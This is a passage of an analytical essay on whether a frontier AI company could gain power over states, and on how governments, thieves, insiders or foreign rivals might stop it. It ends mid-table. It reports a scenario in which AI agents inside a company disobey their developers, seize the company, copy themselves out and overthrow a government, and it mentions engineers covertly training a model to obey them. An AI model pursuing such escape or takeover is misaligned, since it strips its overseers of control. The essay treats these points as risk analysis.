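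Hadshar finds this slowness worrying. An army that avoids AI for years won't learn how to check it properly, and may then adopt it in a hurry when a rival does. She points out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years because the United States feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Slow institutions would also take longer to restrain the company, which could use its best AI internally without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

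Kapoor and colleagues give two more reasons to doubt an easy takeover. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it difficult for one company to be the only one with dangerous capabilities. Open-weight models have stayed close behind the leading models so far, though the same lag would matter much more if AI began to improve itself rapidly. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Overthrowing a government is extremely open-ended. A company can't practise it thousands of times and have a program score the results, and it may get only one attempt.

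For now, these objections are stronger than the replies. No AI company could defeat the American state in a direct contest, and one that tried to build an army would need years and a lot of luck. A company would most plausibly gain power over the state if the government gave it that power voluntarily, by relying on it as the sole supplier of systems the government can't check. That would also take years, unless AI became vastly more capable.

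### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano thinks the leading company might become able to overpower a state very soon. He heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, and later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In November 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down.

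In the published introduction to the interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) describes this as a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Patel's wording is a fair summary, because Christiano was talking about AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. In a passage quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano also says it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or 12 months away.

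Christiano had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, so his view does not promote OpenAI.

Christiano's evidence includes the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Both suggest that AI is improving quickly, but neither tests whether it could defeat a government. A government's reaction to an attack is harder to check than a mathematical proof. Christiano argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people couldn't compete with. This is probably his most important disagreement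 with Kapoor and colleagues, since it determines whether success on checkable tasks would carry over to a struggle for power.

Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Those figures cover about two years, while Christiano's one in three covers a single year, so his estimate implies a much higher yearly chance than Erdil's and may be close to Kokotajlo's.

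Christiano's estimate concerns what AI could do, whether or not anyone at the company wanted it to. He put the chance that AI itself would take over within the year at about 10%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents inside a company stops obeying its developers, takes control of the company and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the American government.

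A company that built AI capable of overpowering a state would gain that power only if it could also keep the AI under control. Otherwise, the AI might first overthrow the chief executive who ordered it to seize power. Christiano thinks that no single current method has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence.

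## Seizure by the home government, thieves or insiders

The government of the leading company's own country is best placed to stop it. Without military force or espionage, it can send police to the company's offices, summon its executives to court and order public agencies to stop buying from it. Thieves or insiders could also take over the company's position without starting a war. The argument's fourth premise, that other people foresee the danger and have the means to intervene, holds if even one of these parties acts in time.

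Theft of the weights or research methods creates a second holder of the technology, because the company keeps everything it had, while a takeover by officials, directors or shareholders usually replaces one holder with another. A government can take over the chips and data centres, or only the right to decide who uses the models and for what. A board or a group of shareholders can take over every decision while the chips stay where they are.

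### What the law lets a government take

The best-known legal tool is the Defense Production Act, which the US Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. It lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue and decide who gets scarce materials. Presidents have used it to build up aluminium and titanium production and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID pandemic, as jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, recounts. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make AI developers report their safety tests and largest computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

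The Act works less well for taking over an AI company. Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A priority order makes sense when the government wants more of something a company already sells, such as masks or steel. If officials demanded a version of Claude that never refused a military request, Anthropic could answer that it makes no such product. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, adds that officials couldn't specify the order properly, because nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its abilities.

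A US president can't seize a company just by declaring an emergency. In April 1952 Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. About eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do this without Congress, and the owners got their mills back. The same remedy would work badly for AI, because officials who had held a data centre for eight weeks could have copied every model in it before a court returned it.

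Congress could also change the law. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. But a full takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, liability and the Constitution, and the Cairo Review predicts that the government would tighten its control gradually. Officials would start with reporting and testing, then set conditions for releasing models, and then move some development into classified facilities. They would consider taking ownership only if these steps failed or a crisis struck, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a large training run that they discovered too late.

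Physical seizure would be fairly quick once it was legal. jhallard estimates that a government could hand an existing data centre to another lab within weeks, if that lab could use it. Redirecting orders for new chips would take months or years.

### The Department of War against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 on contract terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The most serious confrontation so far began when the Department of War wanted to replace those two terms with permission for "all lawful uses".

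The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the label implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while using the Act implies that it is too important to do without.

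Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies started complying the same day. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week.

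The law behind the designation gave Hegseth much less power than this. Congress wrote it in 2010 to stop adversaries from sabotaging sensitive military systems, and it lets the secretary keep a supplier out of those systems. He can't use it to ban the supplier from other agencies or to forbid contractors to deal with the supplier elsewhere. Anthropic made much the same point to its customers on the evening of the announcement, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. The court suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

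The government won a parallel case under a different law, a 2018 procurement act. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to let the department exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that using Claude was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A government can therefore punish a company within hours, while the courts may take a month to suspend the punishment and most of a year to decide whether it was legal.

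Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the department kept its policy and turned to other suppliers. But the government didn't act as if it thought Anthropic was a saboteur. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei a new draft contract and told him "we are very close here". By April, according to news reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) was starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong hacking abilities.

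The department had little direct financial leverage over Anthropic. Their 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about 0.2% of the company's revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. The ban on dealing with contractors was a far greater threat. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026. Its revenue kept growing, but the court had suspended the ban by then, so that growth is weak evidence of how Anthropic would have coped with a lasting ban.

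Hegseth could drop Claude because, as he told Amodei, the department "had many other vendors to choose from". OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. A government facing a dominant company would have no equally good replacement. It would have to accept the company's terms or force it to change them, so the threat to use the Defense Production Act would be the one to take seriously. The dispute is good evidence that officials will confront a leading AI company, even over something much smaller than a threat to the state, but poor evidence about who would win if the government couldn't go elsewhere.

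The dispute was also over who decided how the military used Claude, not over access, since the department already had working copies. Anthropic had no technical means of changing them, switching them off or seeing what soldiers typed into them, and it could enforce its policy only by contract. The department wanted the company to give up its say over military use. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are also among the things a ruler trying to stay in power by force would most want from AI. If Anthropic had given in, that control would have passed from a chief executive to officials who already command an army, and power would have become more concentrated.

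### Pressure to delay models and research

The government had more success when it asked for delays. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that rejected licences for frontier models but invited companies to give officials access to new ones before release, through a voluntary 30-day process. Around the same time, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Cairo Review reports that officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, but gave Anthropic no evidence or details. The restriction took effect even though Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify it.

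Anthropic yielded that time, although it is unclear who had the legal authority to decide. Cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the procedure. The alert reportedly came from Amazon's cloud division. Amazon would lose a lot of money by cutting Anthropic off, but much less by reporting a problem to the government.

The government also reportedly tried to influence research that the companies had not published. In early December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography work and leave any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to *The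 NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), intelligence officials worried that China could steal the work, and it is unclear whether every company paused. The NSA then disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*).

In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had promptly reported the weaknesses, consulted the government about what to publish, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models. They did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If the reports of a request are right, the companies agreed to secrecy but did not publicly agree to stop.

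All this supports the claim that a home government would notice the danger in advance. Officials knew about the cryptography results months before the public did. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". If so, the government can already block some releases.

But officials found out because the companies told them. A company that planned to overpower the state would keep quiet, and the government would have to learn of the plan from inspectors, informants or suppliers. Blocking a release also leaves the company free to use the model for its own research, so a delay might widen its lead. The reported request about cryptography is the more relevant precedent because it concerned research inside the companies, but it is also the case where it is least clear that the government succeeded.

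### Whether a seized company would still work

jhallard argues that a government that took over the leading company would end up with one that was no longer at the frontier. In a hypothetical scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove some of Claude's refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual because the staff resent it. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors start to worry that the government could take the company's inventions, so raising money gets harder just as huge bills for compute fall due. The government provides loan guarantees but demands board seats and security clearances in return, which slow the research further, while competitors hire the people who leave.

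A government that seized a frontier lab could lose staff, because many of the best researchers are already rich and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each and had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but it still hasn't caught up. Chips and talented people are evidently not enough to make a frontier lab. A government that lost even part of the seized lab's staff would probably do worse than Meta.

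The Chinese government has far more power over private companies than the American government does, through data rules, licensing, procurement and the Communist Party. According to the Cairo Review, the Chinese government would still rather steer its AI labs than seize them, because a lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even if the state gave it plenty of computing power.

If the researchers left, the government would still have the seized model and could use it immediately, but at the current pace open-weight models would catch up within months. As long as several companies are competing at the frontier, seizing one of them gives the government a lead of a few months at most.

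Losing the staff would matter much less once AI did the research. If people do three-quarters of the work and their replacements take twice as long, research takes 1.75 times as long. If people do only a tenth of it, research takes 1.1 times as long. People still direct the research at the leading companies, so losing them would be a serious obstacle today. That obstacle shrinks as self-improvement advances, which is also when a government would have most reason to seize the company.

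In jhallard's scenario, the frontier moves to the company's competitors. A dominant compute advantage makes this even less likely, because those competitors would need chips. If the company had most of the chips, its former researchers would know how to build better models but wouldn't have enough compute to do it. The company might then stay ahead for years after being seized, even if it became slow and bureaucratic.

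A model that Anthropic had trained to refuse surveillance work could keep refusing after the government took over. Retraining it would take skilled people or another company's AI, which might delay officials for a few months. But this would be a weak defence, because the government would own the weights and could keep trying.

If the takeover worked, the state would hold the best AI and the chips as well as the army, the police and the tax system, so power would be no less concentrated. The state could reduce the concentration by breaking up the company or making it license its models to competitors. But a government that had put great political effort into getting the technology, and that feared foreign rivals, would be tempted to do neither.

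### What thieves could do with stolen weights

A thief could act much faster than a government. If a frontier model fills six terabytes, the top of the range for Kimi K3.1 Pro, copying it over a one-gigabit connection takes about 13 hours. A thief who sent it out at a hundredth of that speed to avoid attention would need about eight weeks. Research methods might fit in a few documents and take seconds to copy.

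The companies' security seems too weak to stop a determined state. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how a security startup called Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts. Hacktron reached the company's internal code and proposed a harmless change to prove it had access. Access to the code doesn't amount to access to the weights, which companies guard more closely. But the code contains many of the companies' methods, and a state's hackers would have more time and money than a startup.

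Whether the theft ended the leader's advantage would depend on how many chips the thief had. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than its research lead of a few months. If China's compute tripled every year, China would take two years to reach America's present level. Stealing a model could immediately erase the research lead, but China would still have only a ninth of America's compute to run it on.

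The growth model from earlier gives a rough estimate of how quickly a thief would fall behind. If both sides had equally good AI researchers but the leader could run nine times as many, the leader's methods would improve 3 times as fast with λ at 0.5, and 5.8 times as fast with λ at 0.8. Three months after the theft, the thief would have made only as much progress as the leader makes in two to four weeks. A thief who got in once would keep falling behind, but one with permanent access to the leader's systems could stay close indefinitely by stealing each new model.

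Harjas thinks the theft of an automated researcher would wipe out America's lead "at the worst possible moment". This is compatible with Parrack's point about compute. Even if the leader was bound to pull ahead again, it would have no lead for several weeks or months, when it might need one to deal with a model that was behaving dangerously.

Paul Christiano bases his case for a pause on the same problem. He expects that if AI improves explosively, its developers will at some point be unable to control it and will need to slow down. But if a company held back a very powerful model for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that the model, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. Whoever obtained it might not slow down. In Dwarkesh Patel's summary, the labs would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. So Christiano wants labs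 to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets.

This order makes sense, because a company can't secure a model after somebody has copied it. It also makes sense to pause work on algorithms in particular, since a thief can take an algorithm but not a data centre. The weak point is that every company would have to pause, including any that thought its own security was good enough, and nobody knows how long it would take to build defences that could keep out a major state. Christiano would presumably reply that a lead does little for safety if a thief can end it at any moment.

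Theft spreads power more than any other kind of seizure. A thief with few chips couldn't match the leader's research but could still use the stolen model to find and fix weaknesses in its own computers. That would weaken the leader's position as the only source of AI good enough to defend against the leader's own. But if the thief was a foreign state that kept the weights secret, there would be two very powerful holders instead of one. Everyone else would gain a share of the power only if the thief published the weights, which would also give the model to criminals.

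### Boards, founders and shareholders

Insiders could take over a company without copying or confiscating anything. The best-known fight over who makes the decisions at an AI company took place at OpenAI in November 2023. At the time, the board of a nonprofit controlled the company. On November 17, four of the board's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

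OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but couldn't keep him out. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its compute, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. After five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

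OpenAI's employees and Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, decided the outcome after the board fired Sam Altman in 2023. Together, they could have rebuilt most of OpenAI elsewhere, leaving the directors with a nonprofit and few staff. Employees can normally restrain a leader by refusing to cooperate, but in this case they used that power to get one reinstated. If AI had been doing their research, their threat to leave would have mattered much less, and the directors might have won, provided they could get control of the computers.

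Control of OpenAI would have stayed concentrated whether the directors or Altman had won. If the directors had won, four people would have chosen the next chief executive. Altman's return put the company back under a leader its board had just tried and failed to remove. The episode also makes it less plausible that a board can restrain the head of a company that is about to become very powerful, because any later board would know that this attempt failed.

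Anthropic's structure is meant to settle in advance who would win such a fight. The company filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and Fortune described the arrangement that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. The seven co-founders hold that share through a joint company, which loses this control after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining in it.

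This makes some kinds of capture much harder. A competitor, a foreign investor or a billionaire could buy every share on the market and still lose almost any vote. The American government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and Trump said in June that he was interested in public stakes in the leading labs. If the government bought ordinary Anthropic shares, it would get part of the profits but very little control over the company.

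However, the structure mostly protects the control the founders already have. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing their vote, so the founders could eventually control the company while owning little of it. If four of them left, the remaining three would still hold a majority on most questions. The trust is the main check on them. It has no end date, but its power can be amended, so its independence depends on who must agree to a change.

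The trustees could also end up in the same position as OpenAI's directors. They have no financial interest, which is a good reason to trust their judgement, but OpenAI's outside directors owned no equity either, and that didn't help them when the staff and the main supplier of compute opposed them. If a board chosen by the trust dismissed a founder, the other founders would still have their votes, and Amazon, Google and SpaceX would still own most of the data centres.

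Voting rights also don't determine who can log in to the training system. A few engineers could secretly train a model to obey them without owning any shares, and the trustees and founders might not learn for years that they had lost control.

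## When foreign rivals would attack the leader

A foreign government can't take an American AI company to court, put directors on its board or order its suppliers to cut it off. It can spy on the company, steal from it and complain to Washington. If that isn't enough, it can sabotage the company's computers or bomb them, and either could start a war. Foreign rivals therefore need a stronger motive to act than the home government does, which might come from fear that they will soon be unable to act at all.

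### Why a rising power's promises are hard to believe

Every war costs both sides something, so there is always some settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two reasons why sensible governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, so they can't agree on who would win. They may also face the commitment problem behind the fifth premise, where one side would later gain by breaking the settlement.

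Fearon argues that preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects its rival to be too strong later, comes from the commitment problem. To illustrate his model, suppose two states share something worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 10% less than the one before, so owning all of it forever is worth 10. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance from next year on. War costs each side 1, and the winner takes everything for good.

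If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of 10, minus 1, which is 6. If it waits, the rising state will leave it only what it could get by fighting from a weak position. That is 20% of 10, minus 1, which is 1, or 0.9 today because it starts a year later. Even if the rising state gave up everything in the first year, worth 1, to keep the peace, the declining state would get only 1.9 in all, which is less than 6, so it attacks.

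Both states would have been better off with a permanent split of 65% to 35%. This would have been worth 6.5 to the declining state and 3.5 to the rising state, which could expect only 2 from a war. But from the second year the rising state could demand far more, and the declining state would have to give in. The declining state therefore can't put much trust in a promise to stick to the split, even if the rising state means it.

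The declining state fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. He gives the example of 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have pushed harder there anyway, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

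Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the simplest case, power shifts once, both states care a lot about the future, and war destroys a fraction *d* of what they are fighting over. The declining state then fights if its rival's chance of winning would rise by an amount *s* such that *s*(1 − *d*) > *d*. A rise of more than 25 percentage points is therefore enough if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, but no rise is enough if war would destroy half.

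Self-improving AI could shift power unusually far and fast. A tenfold speed-up would fit 30 months of progress into three, leaving the leader very little time to compensate rivals. Sabotage would also destroy much less than war. In Powell's model, if an attack destroyed only 5% of what was at stake, a shift of just over five percentage points would justify it. That threshold is too low for real sabotage, because war in the model permanently settles the dispute, while a cyberattack might only delay a project by a few months.

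Ordinary treaties survive partly because a country that breaks one loses trade and allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that a country with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to fear these losses, since by definition the rest of the world could no longer constrain it. The essay estimates a more than 50% chance that developing superintelligence alone would give a country this advantage. It adds that rivals could live happily with another country's superintelligence, and might even get rich from it, if they could be sure it would never be used against them.

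### What an attack is worth

A simple calculation shows when an attack would make sense. Suppose a rival government values a world of shared power at 1 and life under a dominant leader at *v*. An attack costs it *c*, including any retaliation, and restores shared power with probability *p*. If the rival does nothing, it gets *v*. If it attacks, it gets 1 with probability *p* and *v* otherwise, minus the cost. Attacking is better when

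*p*(1 − *v*) > *c*

| Situation | *v* | *p* | *c* | *p*(1 − *v*) | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | Yes |
| The leader protects its data centres | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 | No |
| The rival trusts the leader's guarantees | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.24 | No |
| The leader can retaliate twice as hard | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.48 | No |

These invented numbers illustrate why the fifth premise matters so much. A leader that can't raise *v* with a believable promise has to rely on defences and threats. A rival may also have its own reasons to expect a tolerable life under the leader. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that countries could probably protect their nuclear weapons well enough to survive an AI-enabled first strike. A nuclear power would then keep much of its independence, and *v* might be high enough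 without any promise.

The calculation assumes that the rival is certain the leader will become dominant. If the rival thinks the probability is only *q*, the gain from attacking shrinks to *q* × *p*(1 − *v*), and in the starting case *q* has to be above 62.5% for an attack to be worthwhile. Few governments are likely to be that sure. In *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, asked why states weren't already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from using export controls. A large part of the answer is probably that states think *q* is low.

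But a rival that waits for certainty may lose its chance. Suppose sabotage reduces the rival's payoff by 0.1, and the rival thinks there is an even chance that the leader is about to become dominant. An attack now is worth 0.14 on average. If the rival could wait until it knew whether the leader would become dominant, and still succeed with probability 0.6, waiting would be worth 0.19, because half the time it would learn that it didn't need to attack. But if the leader's defences had by then reduced the chance of success to 0.3, waiting would be worth 0.07. In that case the rival would attack now, even though it thinks there is a 50% chance that it doesn't need to.

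The leader can also foresee an attack, so it has reasons to hide its progress, to keep rivals unsure, and to hurry, to be safe before they decide whether to attack. Both are risky, because a rival that knows the leader is doing this has more reason to act on weak evidence. The leader could instead slow down or give away some of its strength. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by doing this if it prevents an attack, and that Europe's great powers sometimes let rivals take territory to make up for their own gains.

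### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics.

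The paper's main trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", AI research that runs entirely without people, which is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. A state that saw a rival set thousands of AI systems to work on their own successors would conclude that the rival was trying to dominate everyone or was about to lose control of its AI, and either would be reason enough to interfere.

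A state would first spy on the project and then secretly damage it, for example by corrupting a training run. If the project continued, the state would move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. The proposal also recommends that states tell each other in advance what they would do at each step and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

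Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to work because AI projects are vulnerable. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Security at most labs is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A project could protect itself, but it would have to take time and money away from research and might lose its lead.

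Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage under MAIM would come before the harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They say MAIM would work even if the victim never found out who was responsible, because a state that expects its project to be sabotaged already has a reason not to start it. They hope this deterrence would hold for some years, until states could agree on inspections.

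If foreign rivals would attack a company approaching dominance, no company could become dominant through self-improving AI, at least not openly. Other states would stop it first, or its own government would hold it back to avoid an attack. This would strongly support the claim that dominance is unstable.

### Whether the threat would work

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but AI improves a little at a time, and no single step seems worth fighting over. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". If the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude keeps rising from 26% in September, a rival that didn't attack at 45% will have no obvious reason to attack at 50%.

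MIRI adds that the point when AI does all the research is about the last at which anyone could react. It would rather set the limit on things that are easier to see, such as making advanced chips or gathering huge numbers of them in one place. But several companies would already be over any such limit, so a state that tried to enforce it now would be threatening a whole industry that many countries want.

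Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats don't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. They also say that most forecasts allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence. The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because an AI company, unlike someone attacking a grid, could cross the line by accident or without noticing. It could drift into full automation while it and its rivals were still arguing about the definition.

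A rival would also have to know what was happening inside the company. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that satellites can count data centres but can't detect a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A state could miss a real breakthrough, or it could sabotage a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. The spying needed to avoid these mistakes could itself cause a crisis, because spies who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too.

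Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of their proposal, which is partly meant to improve visibility. But it doesn't support the prediction that rivals would stop a leader, since they can't stop an advance they don't notice. Good spies could make up for much of the poor visibility. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a few spies inside the leading project would give a rival a decent idea of its capabilities and plans.

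If the rival does notice and attacks, MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow the project down. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many buildings with different owners, and operators could stop a spreading attack by turning off the power. In war games that the essay's author took part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects. The author had not yet seen sabotage stop AI development in a game, but admits that the sample is small.

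Even a delay can help a rival a lot. If the rival is three months behind and sabotage delays the leader by six months, the rival takes the lead. Sabotage would work much less well against a leader with most of the world's chips, because the leader could lose half of them and still have more than anyone else. In the earlier example of a company with 40% of world compute and three rivals with 15% each, destroying half the leader's chips would leave it with more than any one rival, but with less than half as much as the three together.

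The threat might also fail to deter a determined leader. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that gives up a project ends up about as badly off as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still push the state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. If it carried on, its rivals would at least know what kind of state they faced. This is a reasonable case for making the threat, but they accept that some leaders might ignore it.

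Fear of escalation may be an even bigger obstacle. Wildeford and Delaney mention that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be more dangerous. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Most people also see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments come to understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

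On balance, the critics have the stronger argument about whether rivals could reliably stop a leader, but they are less convincing when they dispute that rivals would try. Secret sabotage costs little, governments already prepare for it, and it is worth trying even when the chance of success is fairly low. A government would attack buildings only if it were nearly certain of the danger and willing to risk a nuclear war, and such governments are probably rare.

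### When a company's project becomes a state's problem

The theory of preventive war is about states, but a company would own the leading AI. A rival government would probably care less about who owns the project than about who could stop it and who might end up using the AI. The American government has already restricted access to one Claude model and has reportedly held back others, so a foreign rival could reasonably conclude that Washington wants a project to continue if it hasn't stopped it.

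Governments have held other governments responsible for the actions of private groups. In 2001 the United States invaded Afghanistan because the Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda, although the Taliban had not carried out the September 11 attacks. A rival could more easily make this case against Washington if the American military used the company's best models, or if Washington had ignored a warning about the project.

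The American government might have little control over what the company was doing. MIRI suggests that a government could let private firms keep working towards superintelligence because it feared that interfering would make it lose the race. To foreign rivals, this would look much the same as a national programme.

Private ownership gives a rival one easier option than attacking. A company that might become able to overpower states also threatens its own government, so the rival can share what its spies have found with that government and ask it to step in. This requires almost nothing of the rival compared with a missile strike, and the home government can act with far less risk. But it works only if the home government can still restrain the company and would rather do that than take over the lead for itself.

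The company gets military protection without building an army. Its data centres are on American soil, so bombing them would be an attack on the United States. This makes an attack riskier for the rival, but it also means that a private company's decisions could draw the country into a war its government never chose.

Guarantees to a foreign rival become harder to give, because neither the company nor its government can make promises for the other. The government doesn't control the company, but might take it over. The rival would have to believe both of them, and believe that neither would change its mind after an election or a change of chief executive.

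### The choice to race or hold back

Before a rival has to decide whether to attack, both sides decide how fast to go. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the usual argument for racing as a table of payoffs, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B each get more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

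Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the order is wrong because racing makes war and loss of control more likely, even for the winner, and coming first might not bring domination. If racing alone is worth less than 3, the best response to a rival that holds back is to hold back too. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. A country that races also makes its opponent more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues, including both of them, wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence.

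The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has analysed the decision to start recursive self-improvement in a similar way. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives each of two players a benefit of 1 for starting it. Each process that somebody starts also does expected damage *r* to both players. The result depends on how large *r* is:

| Damage *r* | Both start | One starts alone (starter, other) | Neither starts | What the players do |
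|---|---|---|---|---|
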